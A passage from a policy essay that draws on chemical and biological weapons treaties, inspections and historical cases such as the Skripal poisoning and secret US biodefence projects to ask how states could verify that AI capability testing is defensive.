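The monitored state can also safely give only so much access. If it gives more, the monitor learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if the access that the monitored state can safely give is enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that some agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, when inspection exposes nothing else of military value.

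Iraq is their clearest example of the two requirements conflicting. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of the Special Security Organization, whose staff had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials nevertheless took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Saddam had strong reasons to refuse whether or not he had weapons, so the likelihood ratio should have been close to one.

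Inspection can expose weakness too. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it was relying on other countries not knowing this.

An AI laboratory would have both worries. To judge whether its testing was defensive, an inspector would want to see transcripts, working exploits and lists of unrepaired flaws, all of which would help a rival attack. The results might also reveal how far behind the laboratory's models were. Even a bare score can be sensitive. Hickey gives the example of an evaluation showing that a model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher, which a state might well decide not to share.

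### Technologies that are hard to inspect

How much an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, rather than attack from defence. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

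Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, but the technology is not very integrated. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to get inside. But they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, and governments have been willing to admit inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in a "dead zone" of technologies that are hard to distinguish and used almost everywhere. They studied 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, space technology since 1970 and biological technology since 1953. Only the last led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

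In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, because a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on these weapons, and that closer checking would require disclosures that could create an unacceptable risk.

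Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable problems for the same reasons. This is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of their 24 technologies and they left out components such as microprocessors, which an AI agreement might try to count.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. Later it moved its missiles into hardened silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart, partly because of where and how the Soviet Union deployed them. A state that wanted outsiders to recognise its AI testing as defensive could likewise organise it differently from its offensive work, but outsiders would need to be able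 to check the difference.

Hickey applies the two scales to each stage of an AI system's life, and rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, training data as hard, and compute as slightly easier. Specialised military hardware is the easiest, because outsiders can watch where a state tests and deploys it. Models become harder to distinguish as they become more general, because a model that can plan a long project for a company may also be able to plan a military operation.

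Hickey also suggests comparing an improvement in civilian models with the military improvement that follows from it. If the two are nearly equal, outsiders can learn little from whether a model is labelled civilian. In 2024 Hickey judged that civilian improvements added very little to military capability, because armed forces had hardly begun to use such models and the models were not reliable enough. American intelligence agencies' work with Mythos suggests that this is no longer true in cybersecurity.

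One of Hickey's remedies is to run more evaluations and share the less sensitive results, so that states know more about what each other's models can do. This could prevent some wild overestimates. But Chen Yixin complained about the ability of American models, and a more accurate score might only have confirmed his fears.

### Proving that something is absent

A state accused of running an offensive programme may have to show that no such programme exists. Finding nothing is evidence of that, but its strength depends on how good the search was. If inspectors would find a hidden programme nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the earlier invented suspicion of 20% to about 2%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the suspicion falls only to about 18%.

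American intelligence analysts were in the second position before the Iraq war. Iraq had concealed weapons work in the past, so they did not expect to see direct evidence and were not reassured by its absence. They concluded that the programmes continued, almost entirely on the basis of presumption. Their reasoning was understandable, but it was a poor basis for certainty.

Scholars disagree about whether inspectors could have done better. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspections could not prove the negative. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors, with permanent access to every suspicious site, could have satisfied Washington. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country at modest cost after the invasion. But Saddam's government had fallen by then, so the searchers did not need its permission. Their success shows that a thorough search was physically possible,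 but not that a government in power would have accepted one.

Inspectors would find it harder to rule out secret AI testing than secret uranium enrichment, even in a state that cooperated fully. They can watch every building where someone might enrich uranium, but a copy of a model's weights and a harness for running it could be in any building with suitable computers, including one abroad.

### Whether better monitoring helps

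Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make verification harder. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Each would hand over records of how it used its chips. Better analysis of those records could detect more cheating, but it could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. Fearing this, the monitored state would hand over less. The monitoring state would then become less certain and ask for more, and opponents at home could use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, leaving less room for agreement.

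This is possible, but it depends on which effect is larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a verifier needs four days' access a month and the prover can safely allow six. New software reduces the verifier's need to three days but also uncovers more of the prover's other secrets. If the prover can now safely allow only two days, agreement is no longer possible. If it can still allow five, agreement is as easy as before and the inspections are shorter. Daley reasons carefully but offers no data on which result is more likely.

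Cold War experience mostly points towards the happier result. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but later limited missiles through the SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the growing difference between missiles and space rockets mattered more. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers. In either account, better monitoring did not hinder an agreement.

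In the 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. These included a sensor at a Soviet missile plant, which reduced what the Soviets had to expose because it could detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

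Satellites, though, did not need Soviet permission. Refusing to sign a treaty would not have hidden the silos, so Moscow had less reason to fear that an agreement would expose them. Daley's argument applies to information that the prover can withhold. A large training run falls between these cases, since outsiders can see the data centre and its power supply but not the records inside.

Capability testing is close to the other extreme. A single test run has nothing a satellite could photograph, so the verifier would depend almost entirely on records the prover supplies. Daley's argument may therefore fit testing better than the training runs it was written about.

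As a remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring so that proof of compliance can be separated from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what information leaves. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government. For a training run, the inspected state might have to prove only that the total amount of computation stayed below a limit, and engineers are working on ways to do that without revealing anything else. The purpose of a testing programme is much harder to reduce to a number. The best evidence of it would be what the testers attacked, which flaws they found and whom they told, but a rival could use much of that information in its own attacks.

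## Limits on quantity and place: the chemical weapons rules

The purpose of a chemical defence programme is also hard to reduce to a number, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly did so. The treaty came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans chemical weapons but lets members make nerve agents, which disable an enzyme the nervous system needs, in order to develop protection against them. A laboratory doing this work may hold the same poison as one preparing an attack.

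### Purpose, type and quantity

A *purpose criterion* is a treaty rule that permits or bans an activity according to what it is for. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar criterion for germs and toxins.

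Because the definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose, nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the definition covers unknown and future chemicals as well as familiar ones. The drawback is that any government can claim a permitted purpose.

Article II therefore adds that the types and quantities of the chemicals must fit the purpose. In *Fundamental Provisions*, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes this as protection against abuse of the intent test. According to the American analysis, for example, a state can't justify nerve gas as a way to capture escaping prisoners, because it is the wrong type of chemical. A laboratory that claimed to test gas masks but stored several tonnes of agent would have too much for that purpose.

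### One tonne and one small plant

The treaty sets numerical limits on the most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in Schedule 1. These are nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The state may never hold more than 1 tonne of them in total, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. Part VI also limits where a state can make them.

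| Place | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The national total of 1 tonne; vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres together, ignoring those of 5 litres or less | Yes |
| One further facility per state | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes, for any amount |
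| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes, above 100 g a year |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year | No |

The rules are strictest for defence. A defence laboratory that makes even a milligram of a Schedule 1 chemical has to declare it to the OPCW, while a medical laboratory can make 50 g in a year without declaring it.

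The limits on vessels would slow a state trying to build a stockpile quickly, and inspectors can check them by examining the equipment. The state must send the OPCW the location and a technical description of any new facility at least 180 days before work begins, and give the same notice of planned changes. At least 90 days before each year starts, it declares what it expects to make and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what it made, used and transferred. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with on-site instruments.

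At the small-scale facility, inspectors confirm that the state has declared its quantities correctly and has no more than a tonne. They don't have to work out what anyone intends. At the smaller facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose. This still requires some judgement about purpose, but they can make it by asking how much agent a given set of experiments needs, which chemists can debate using figures.

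A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people. The one-tonne limit makes more sense as a restraint on armies, whose Cold War stockpiles reached tens of thousands of tonnes.

Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, its main defence laboratory. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the OPCW inspected it in 2025 and left no unresolved issues. British sites have had one Schedule 1 inspection every other year since 2013. In 2025 the government licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. The licensing is partly meant to keep the national total below a tonne.

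The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 24 states had declared planned work at Schedule 1 facilities for the year by 31 March 2026. China, Iran, Britain and the United States were among them, so governments that distrust one another file the same forms about some of their most sensitive chemical work.

### The Czech synthesis of A-230

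In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. Russia denied involvement and claimed the poison could have come from other countries that had researched such agents, including the Czech Republic.

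The Czech prime minister rejected this. Then, on 2 May, President Miloš Zeman told a television interviewer that the country had produced and stored a novichok, A-230, "in insignificant amounts". RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Vladimir Putin's spokesman cited the remark as proof that Britain's position was untenable.

Two days later the Czech foreign ministry tried to limit the damage. Its *MFA Statement on the Alleged Occurrence of the Novichok Chemical Agent* said that the army's research institute in Brno had examined "a few micrograms" of A-230, disposed of it immediately and stored none. But RFE/RL's report on the statement gave the amount as a few millilitres.

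A few millilitres of such a liquid would weigh a few grams, about a million times as much as a few micrograms. The smaller figure appears on the ministry's own website, so the larger one may just be a reporting error. The sample itself was the best evidence, but outsiders could not weigh it because the institute had destroyed it, which was the safe thing to do with a nerve agent.

Officials also disagreed about whether the institute had "produced" anything. The Czech government's *No substance of the Novichok type has ever been produced*, issued on 7 May 2018, described a "microsynthesis" in 2017 as part of a programme to protect soldiers and civilians. The government argued that this did not count as production because the institute had not isolated the substance. But it conceded that Zeman was right under a Czech law that treats any chemical reaction as production.

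The Convention supports Zeman's usage. Article II defines production as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction", with no minimum amount. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, as revised in 2022, adds that production can include some by-products and intermediate chemicals that nobody isolates. The foreign ministry's statement that microsynthesis "is not considered as a production" under the Convention is therefore hard to defend. The ministry's assurance that the institute had OPCW approval is also a little odd, since under Part VI the state approves such facilities and the OPCW inspects them.

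The Czechs did not necessarily break the rules. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 in 2017, so the 10 kg limit and the duty to declare any amount did not yet apply to A-230. Only the general test in Article II applied, and a few grams would easily fit a protective purpose.

The OPCW then added to the confusion about amounts. Its director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the New York Times that the Salisbury attackers had used "50, 100g or so", whereas research would need only 5 to 10 g. On those figures, quantity seemed to distinguish an attack from an experiment. The BBC's *Russian spy poisoning* reports that the OPCW soon corrected him, saying that it could not estimate the amount but that it was probably milligrams.

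If the corrected figure of 100 mg is right, the attackers needed only between a hundredth and a fiftieth of the amount Üzümcü considered normal for research. The 10 kg that a state may make each year for protection would be enough for 100,000 such attacks.

The quantity rule could therefore show that the Czech programme was not building an arsenal, whichever figure was right, but it could not rule out a link to Salisbury. A few millilitres would have been more than enough for the attack, though a few micrograms would have been far too little. The better Czech defence was that the Salisbury poison was a different substance, A-234.

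*The Skripal case*, McLeish's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison and found it highly pure, but did not say who had made it. A Russian defence ministry expert argued that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make a novichok. A rival could therefore suspect any state that had made one for defensive research.

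### Undeclared sites and unlisted agents

Routine inspections cover sites that states have declared. Under the Convention, a member that suspects any other site in another member state can ask the OPCW for a *challenge inspection* there. No member had requested one by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). That includes Russia in the case of Brno and Britain in the case of Russia.

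Instead, members have asked the OPCW for other missions, such as the visits Britain requested after Salisbury. Inspectors on those visits could collect samples from the victims and the places where they fell ill, but they would have needed Russian consent or a challenge inspection to search the suspected source. Russia proposed a joint inquiry with Britain, but only six members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted for it. Governments may also doubt that a challenge inspection would find much, because a laboratory can destroy a few grams of agent before the inspectors arrive, and finding nothing would help to clear the accused state.

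Russia is not among the 24 states that declared planned Schedule 1 work for 2026. In 2020 the investigative network Bellingcat alleged that two Russian institutes had led a continuing novichok weapons programme since 2010. If so, a limit on declared facilities would not have revealed the programme.

The list of chemicals also lagged behind the threat. Newspapers had written about novichoks in the early 1990s, but members did not add any to Schedule 1 until November 2019, after proposals from Russia and from a group made up of Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. This was the first change to the Schedules since the treaty came into force. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, it added four entries: two for large families of novichoks, one for a single further novichok, and one for two families of carbamates, another kind of poison.

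The additions took effect on 7 June 2020. States could continue their existing defensive work with these agents but had to bring it under the rules. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state had to declare any existing undeclared facility by 2 October 2020 if it wanted the work there to continue the next year. The facility would then need an agreement on inspection procedures and a first inspection.

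That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. McLeish reports that the OPCW found an agent similar to the new entries but not covered by them. It still counted as a chemical weapon under the purpose criterion, but a laboratory working with it would not have had to declare it under Schedule 1.

### What could be counted in AI testing

A treaty on AI testing would need something to count, and compute is the obvious choice because chips are physical and cost money. But a limit high enough for honest testing would also allow many attacks. If each state could spend a hypothetical $1 million a year on cyber tests, that would pay for nearly 6,000 break-ins at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

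The ceiling would also become looser as models improved, whereas a kilogram of nerve agent is no deadlier now than it was in 1997. The older OpenAI model that failed on Zero Energy would have achieved no break-ins with the same budget.

Negotiators could instead limit how many copies of a model run at once. But the attack on Hugging Face involved only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's evaluation. A limit low enough to prevent an attack of that size would also have prevented the evaluation.

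Counting tasks would bring back the Czech argument about definitions. A 32-step attack on a network could count as one task or 32, and negotiators would have to decide whether a second attempt counted as another task. The number of tasks would also be a poor measure of danger. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, while Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme came from work on a single problem. Staff numbers would be a poor measure too, because that attack needed only one human researcher.

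The model itself is the hardest thing to limit by quantity. Half as much nerve agent can generally poison fewer people, so it makes sense to treat 100 g differently from a tonne. But a state either has a working copy of a model's weights or it doesn't, and if it has one, it can make as many more as it has room to store. Running a copy does not use it up. The same is true of a working exploit, which is usually a much smaller file. In this respect cyber weapons are more like the poison used in Salisbury than like a battlefield stockpile, because a tiny amount is enough.

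Copying also defeats the arithmetic that chemical inspectors rely on. For each chemical, they can compare

closing stock = opening stock + made + received − used − sent away

with what is actually in the store. If a laboratory starts the year with 2 kg, makes 5 kg and uses 4 kg, it should have 3 kg left. If inspectors find only 2.6 kg, somebody has to explain the missing 400 g. Someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original where it was, and the inventory still balances. Nor can a state easily prove that it has deleted its last copy.

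### Limiting access, copies and places

Part VI also restricts places and transfers, and these rules would suit AI better than its limits on amounts. States could agree to test the most capable models without safeguards only at declared sites, on machines that hold a registered number of copies and have no internet connection. They could list the people allowed to use these models, and license companies as Britain licenses its 11 chemical users. Part VI requires both states to give 30 days' notice before one sends a Schedule 1 chemical to the other, and forbids the recipient to pass it on to a third state. The same rules could apply to transfers of model weights.

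This would reduce the number of people who could steal or misuse a dangerous file, though the file would still be dangerous. It would also make the verifiers' job simpler, because if they found a model without safeguards running at an undeclared site, they could report a breach without having to prove what the model was for. Under the chemical weapons rules, a defence laboratory that makes a milligram of nerve agent at an undeclared site is likewise in breach, however good its reasons.

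Such a system would have to allow for honest mistakes. The OPCW's handbook notes that laboratories often can't predict which chemicals they will need, and that inspectors sometimes find chemicals that weren't in the annual forecast. The inspectors then record the discrepancy and ask the state to declare the chemical. Forecasting would be even harder for an AI laboratory, which might not know in January which models would exist by June.

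For the same reason, the 180-day notice period could apply to buildings but hardly to models. The British institute reported a model's first success on a small, weakly defended network less than eight months before it reported on Zero Energy. A six-month wait would have taken up most of that time, and defenders would have lost the warning that testing is supposed to give them.

A declared site would also be easier for a rival to target. Part VI requires detailed diagrams and an equipment inventory of the small-scale facility. For an AI laboratory, similar documents could help a foreign intelligence service work out how to steal the weights. The parties could withhold the network plans and let inspectors look only at the cables leaving the building, but the inspectors would then know less about what was happening inside.

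Limits on place can work only while a state controls every copy of a model. They would do little for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months. If inspectors came every other year, as they do for British Schedule 1 work, the abilities that were restricted at one visit would probably be available in open-weight models long before the next.

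## Secret biodefence work and the lack of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has 189 members, allows states to work with deadly germs for defence. No inspectors visit their laboratories, so other members have to trust that the work is defensive. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention do visit the laboratories that states declare.

### The two halves of Article I

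Article I of the convention treats germs differently from the devices that spread them. States may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a purpose criterion like the one in the chemical treaty, but it has no one-tonne ceiling or other numerical limit. Such a limit would be less useful for germs, because a laboratory with a gram of anthrax can grow more whenever it likes. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* points out that a large quantity may also be innocent, because vaccine makers have to grow pathogens in bulk.

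Article I is stricter about weapons, equipment and means of delivery. It bans any "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", with no exception for defence. Enemark argues that "designed" refers to how an object is engineered, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint, for example, is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, even a museum run by a member state could not keep a germ bomb. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, explained that a looser rule would have let countries build every component of a weapon in the name of defence.

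Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research. When President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, his government still allowed research into their "offensive aspects" where defence required it, but didn't specify what that research could include. A White House memorandum of 1975 permitted studies of vulnerability but didn't mention creating new pathogens. These omissions left room for *threat assessment*, which means building or imitating a weapon, or part of one, to learn how to defend against it.

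### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. Almost everything the public knows about them comes from the article's three reporters, who also wrote the book *Germs*.

In the late 1990s the CIA hired Battelle, a large research contractor, for a project called Clear Vision. Battelle copied a Soviet *bomblet*, a small bomb that a warhead releases over its target, filled the copies with a harmless substitute for a germ agent, and tested how they fell and how well they spread their contents. Some government lawyers thought this was legal because nobody intended to attack anyone. Other officials objected that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) reports that CIA lawyers cleared the project and that CIA officials said the bomblets were not working weapons because they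 had no fuses. Rosenberg, who chaired a group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, replied that the testers must have set them off somehow to see how the contents spread.

Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely of the three to have breached the treaty, and the treaty's text supports him. An accurate copy of a bomb is still designed as a bomb, even if its owner has yet to add a fuse. American officials may have relied on US law, which exempts delivery systems meant for protective purposes, but the treaty has no such exemption.

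Project Bacchus, run by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1999 and 2000, tested whether terrorists could assemble an anthrax factory from commercial equipment unnoticed. The agency built a working plant that produced about two pounds of bacteria in particles small enough to inhale. The project's best defence was that the bacteria were harmless. But the same fermenters would have produced a deadly agent if used with anthrax, and Article I bans "equipment" as well as bombs. Enemark calls the project's legality questionable at best, though it is harder to judge than Clear Vision because manufacturers had designed the equipment for ordinary industry.

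In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The scientists had added genes from a related bacterium, and the strain killed hamsters given Russia's standard vaccine. The agency wanted to make no more than a gram, to learn whether the strain would also defeat the American vaccine. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, describes this only as a plan, while Enemark writes as if the agency had carried it out. Jefferson has the strongest case for being protective, since the strain already existed and a country needs to know whether its vaccine works. But a rival would see an intelligence agency making anthrax that might resist the standard vaccine.

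The Bush administration said that all three projects complied with the convention because their purpose was defensive. That justification can apply to Jefferson, which falls under the purpose criterion, but not to Clear Vision if Enemark and Leonard are right about delivery devices.

### Missing declarations and a rejected protocol

Every year, members of the convention are supposed to report on their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. These reports are *confidence-building measures*, steps that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. The United States had presented its own reports as a model for other countries, but they did not include Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson.

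Rosenberg thinks officials had conveniently assumed they needed to declare only the Pentagon's official biodefence programme. That would leave out work by the CIA, the Energy Department and some parts of the Pentagon. Tucker adds that if Iran had run the same projects in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty.

Inspections might have revealed the projects. For six years, members had been negotiating a protocol to the convention that would have required declarations, site visits and investigations of suspicious outbreaks. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, weeks before the newspaper's report. *United States Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, gives two American objections, that cheats could evade the inspections and that inspectors could steal commercial secrets from drug companies.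 Both objections can be true. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the access needed to deter cheating may have been more than the United States was willing to give.

Rosenberg suspects that the US government was also protecting its secret biodefence work. Two weeks before the rejection, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies did biological work whose purpose raised "ambiguities", and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures. This is good evidence that secrecy influenced the American position. Rosenberg also claims that Mahley came to agree with the rejection after seeing work done under Project Jefferson, but names no source. Tucker also lists protecting classified threat assessment among the reasons for the decision, but neither account shows that it was the main reason.

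### Learning defence from offence

The reasoning behind the projects was about sixty years old. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, traces it to a committee of American scientists that reported in February 1942. The committee thought it obvious that preparing a defence "necessitates a knowledge of the offense", and that research must supply this knowledge if experience could not. That November, the scientist Paul Fildes passed on the British government's view that offensive studies were "valueless until they are taken to a stage of complete realism".

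Britain and the United States had little solid intelligence about enemy germ programmes, so planners assumed that Germany and Japan had already tried whatever British and American scientists found possible. According to an estimate from January 1944, it was "safe to assume" that the Germans were much further ahead with anthrax. After the war it turned out that Germany had no such programme. Japan did have one, and NTI reports that it had spread plague, anthrax and other diseases among Chinese soldiers and civilians. By then the United States had spent over $44 million, and the Allied programmes were larger and far more sophisticated than those they were meant to match.

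The American wartime effort produced only one successful vaccine, for rinderpest, a cattle disease. American and Canadian researchers built up a stock of it and developed a version that was quicker to make. No one considered studying the virus as a weapon until after this work.

Okutani's dissertation, *Structuring Biodefense* (2007), finds a similar pattern over a longer period. From 1941 to 1969, secret threat assessment led to a stockpile of weapons but few medical defences. After 1969 the Army's medical researchers worked mostly in the open and improved vaccines and treatments. The comparison favours them because they had better biology and nearly three decades of weapons data to draw on, but they made this progress without a classified offensive programme alongside.

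### The argument over threat assessment

After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five Americans, civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million in the 2001 budget to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. Some of the money went to a new threat-assessment centre at Fort Detrick, where the United States had once done germ warfare research. In February 2004 the centre's deputy director, George Korch, summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." Enemark remarks that the same words would describe an offensive programme.

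The government argued that studying new threats early would shorten the wait between the appearance of, say, a drug-resistant germ and a treatment for it. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, defended such work as critical to national biodefence. A government can't prepare equally for every germ, and Petro and Carus wrote that threat assessments ideally show policymakers clearly which research and countermeasures should come first.

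Tucker had already argued against such work in October 2004. Terrorists were nowhere near making engineered germs, Tucker wrote, and analysts who tried to guess what an enemy would invent were likely to imagine what they would do themselves. Tucker calls this "mirror-imaging", and the wartime estimates of Germany are a good example. New germs could also leak, since a researcher can carry a culture out of a laboratory in a small plastic vial, and the material in the anthrax letters already pointed to someone with biodefence experience. Finally, a rival alarmed by the work might start its own, which is another case of the security dilemma.

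Some threat-assessment experiments are easier to defend than others. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated an Australian experiment that had made mousepox more dangerous, then showed that a combination of antiviral drugs could protect mice from the modified virus. This suggested that doctors might be able to treat an engineered smallpox too. The work was useful defensive research on a danger that was already public. Later the team made the same change to cowpox, which can infect people, reportedly to see how easily someone could do it to smallpox. Enemark objects that such work is hard to call necessary when the threat it creates exists only in a scientist's imagination.

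It therefore seems reasonable to let scientists reproduce a threat that somebody else has made, but not invent one. Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the Fort Detrick work, promised something close to this. He said the centre would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might have to act on validated information that someone else had done so. That information could be classified, however, and a foreign government could not check an American spy's secret report the way anyone could look up the Russian anthrax paper that prompted Jefferson.

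Governments also judge each other's work more harshly than their own. In 2005 the US State Department assessed that China retained part of an offensive germ programme, and cited as a concern research that Chinese military scientists had published on how well bacteria survive in the air. Enemark sees a double standard, because the United States was planning research on the same subject at Fort Detrick.

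### What the annual reports reveal

More states now file the annual reports than ever before. *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), from CBW Events, which covers the convention's meetings, counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, when about three in five members took part. States had filed another 101 by mid-August 2025, and that year's total looked likely to set a record. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's support unit, said that month that 35 members had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020.

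The reports that states file may get little scrutiny. According to Feakes's presentation, recorded in the United Nations' *Measures on confidence-building and transparency* (2025), about 65% of the 2025 reports were available only to other governments. At a workshop in 2024, his staff asked some 60 of the national officials responsible for the reports whether they looked at other countries' reports. Only 7% said they did so regularly, and 29% said they never did. Feakes also warned that the reports were not designed for assessing compliance and could not replace verification. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) notes that the convention has no set procedure for following up what states report.

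An accurate report can also mislead by omission. In 1973, soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, which the military paid to develop new biological weapons. Outsiders thought it was a state drugs company developing vaccines. A form could have accurately listed one of its sites as a vaccine plant without mentioning the weapons work. Only a visit could have caught the omission, but a visitor would have found much of the equipment that a real vaccine maker needs.

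Soviet officials in turn distrusted the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet germ-weapons scientist who later defected, recalled that his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's 1969 announcement and thought the American programme had only become more secret. The United States did destroy its stockpile, and more than 2,000 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, but this did not reassure the Soviets because they could not check it.

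### Russia's complaint of 2022

A member with a complaint can call for a consultative meeting under Article V. Cuba did this after the insect pest *Thrips palmi* appeared there in 1996, accusing the United States of spreading it. NTI reports that Cuba brought no scientific evidence and that most representatives present thought the charge was political.

In 2022 Russia used the same procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it and said the laboratories worked on public health. Members met in Geneva that September but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, but on 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

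Russia won little support in the vote, but the vote did not settle what the laboratories had been doing. Earlier American secrecy had made such accusations easier to sustain. NTI says Russia has answered charges about its own programme by pointing to the many high-containment laboratories in the United States. In August 2026 Russian diplomats were still pressing a proposal on military laboratories overseas.

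### A code of conduct and unfinished talks

In November 2002, with the inspection protocol dead, nine non-governmental organisations proposed a draft code of conduct for biodefence. Rosenberg's paper reproduces it. The draft had six main points:

- The ban on agents without a peaceful justification covers those that harm animals, plants, materials or the environment as well as people.
- Police work and riot control are not peaceful purposes.
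- Nobody may build or possess a delivery device designed for hostile use, even for defence.
- States may keep results confidential, but not the types or locations of their defensive work.
- States should not create new agents for threat assessment, even by changing a single gene.
- States should not turn live agents into weapons for defensive purposes. Any exceptional work of this kind should stay at laboratory-bench scale, and states should declare it.

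Of the three American projects, the code would have prohibited only Clear Vision outright. Jefferson and Bacchus would have conflicted with it mainly because they were secret. Jefferson aimed to reproduce an existing strain, so the rule against new agents would not have covered it, and Bacchus used harmless bacteria and built no delivery device. This focus on secrecy may be right, since other countries would have worried less about Jefferson if it had been openly declared.

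The code also defined a biodefence programme as all government and private work on defence against biological weapons, whichever agency does it. Under that definition, the United States could not have left out the CIA's bomblets by declaring only the Pentagon's official programme.

But the code was not binding. Its sponsors hoped it would help governments judge one another's good faith, but said it was no substitute for verification. A state that wanted to cheat could have endorsed every point. The state doing the work would also presumably have decided for itself which cases were exceptional under the rule on live agents.

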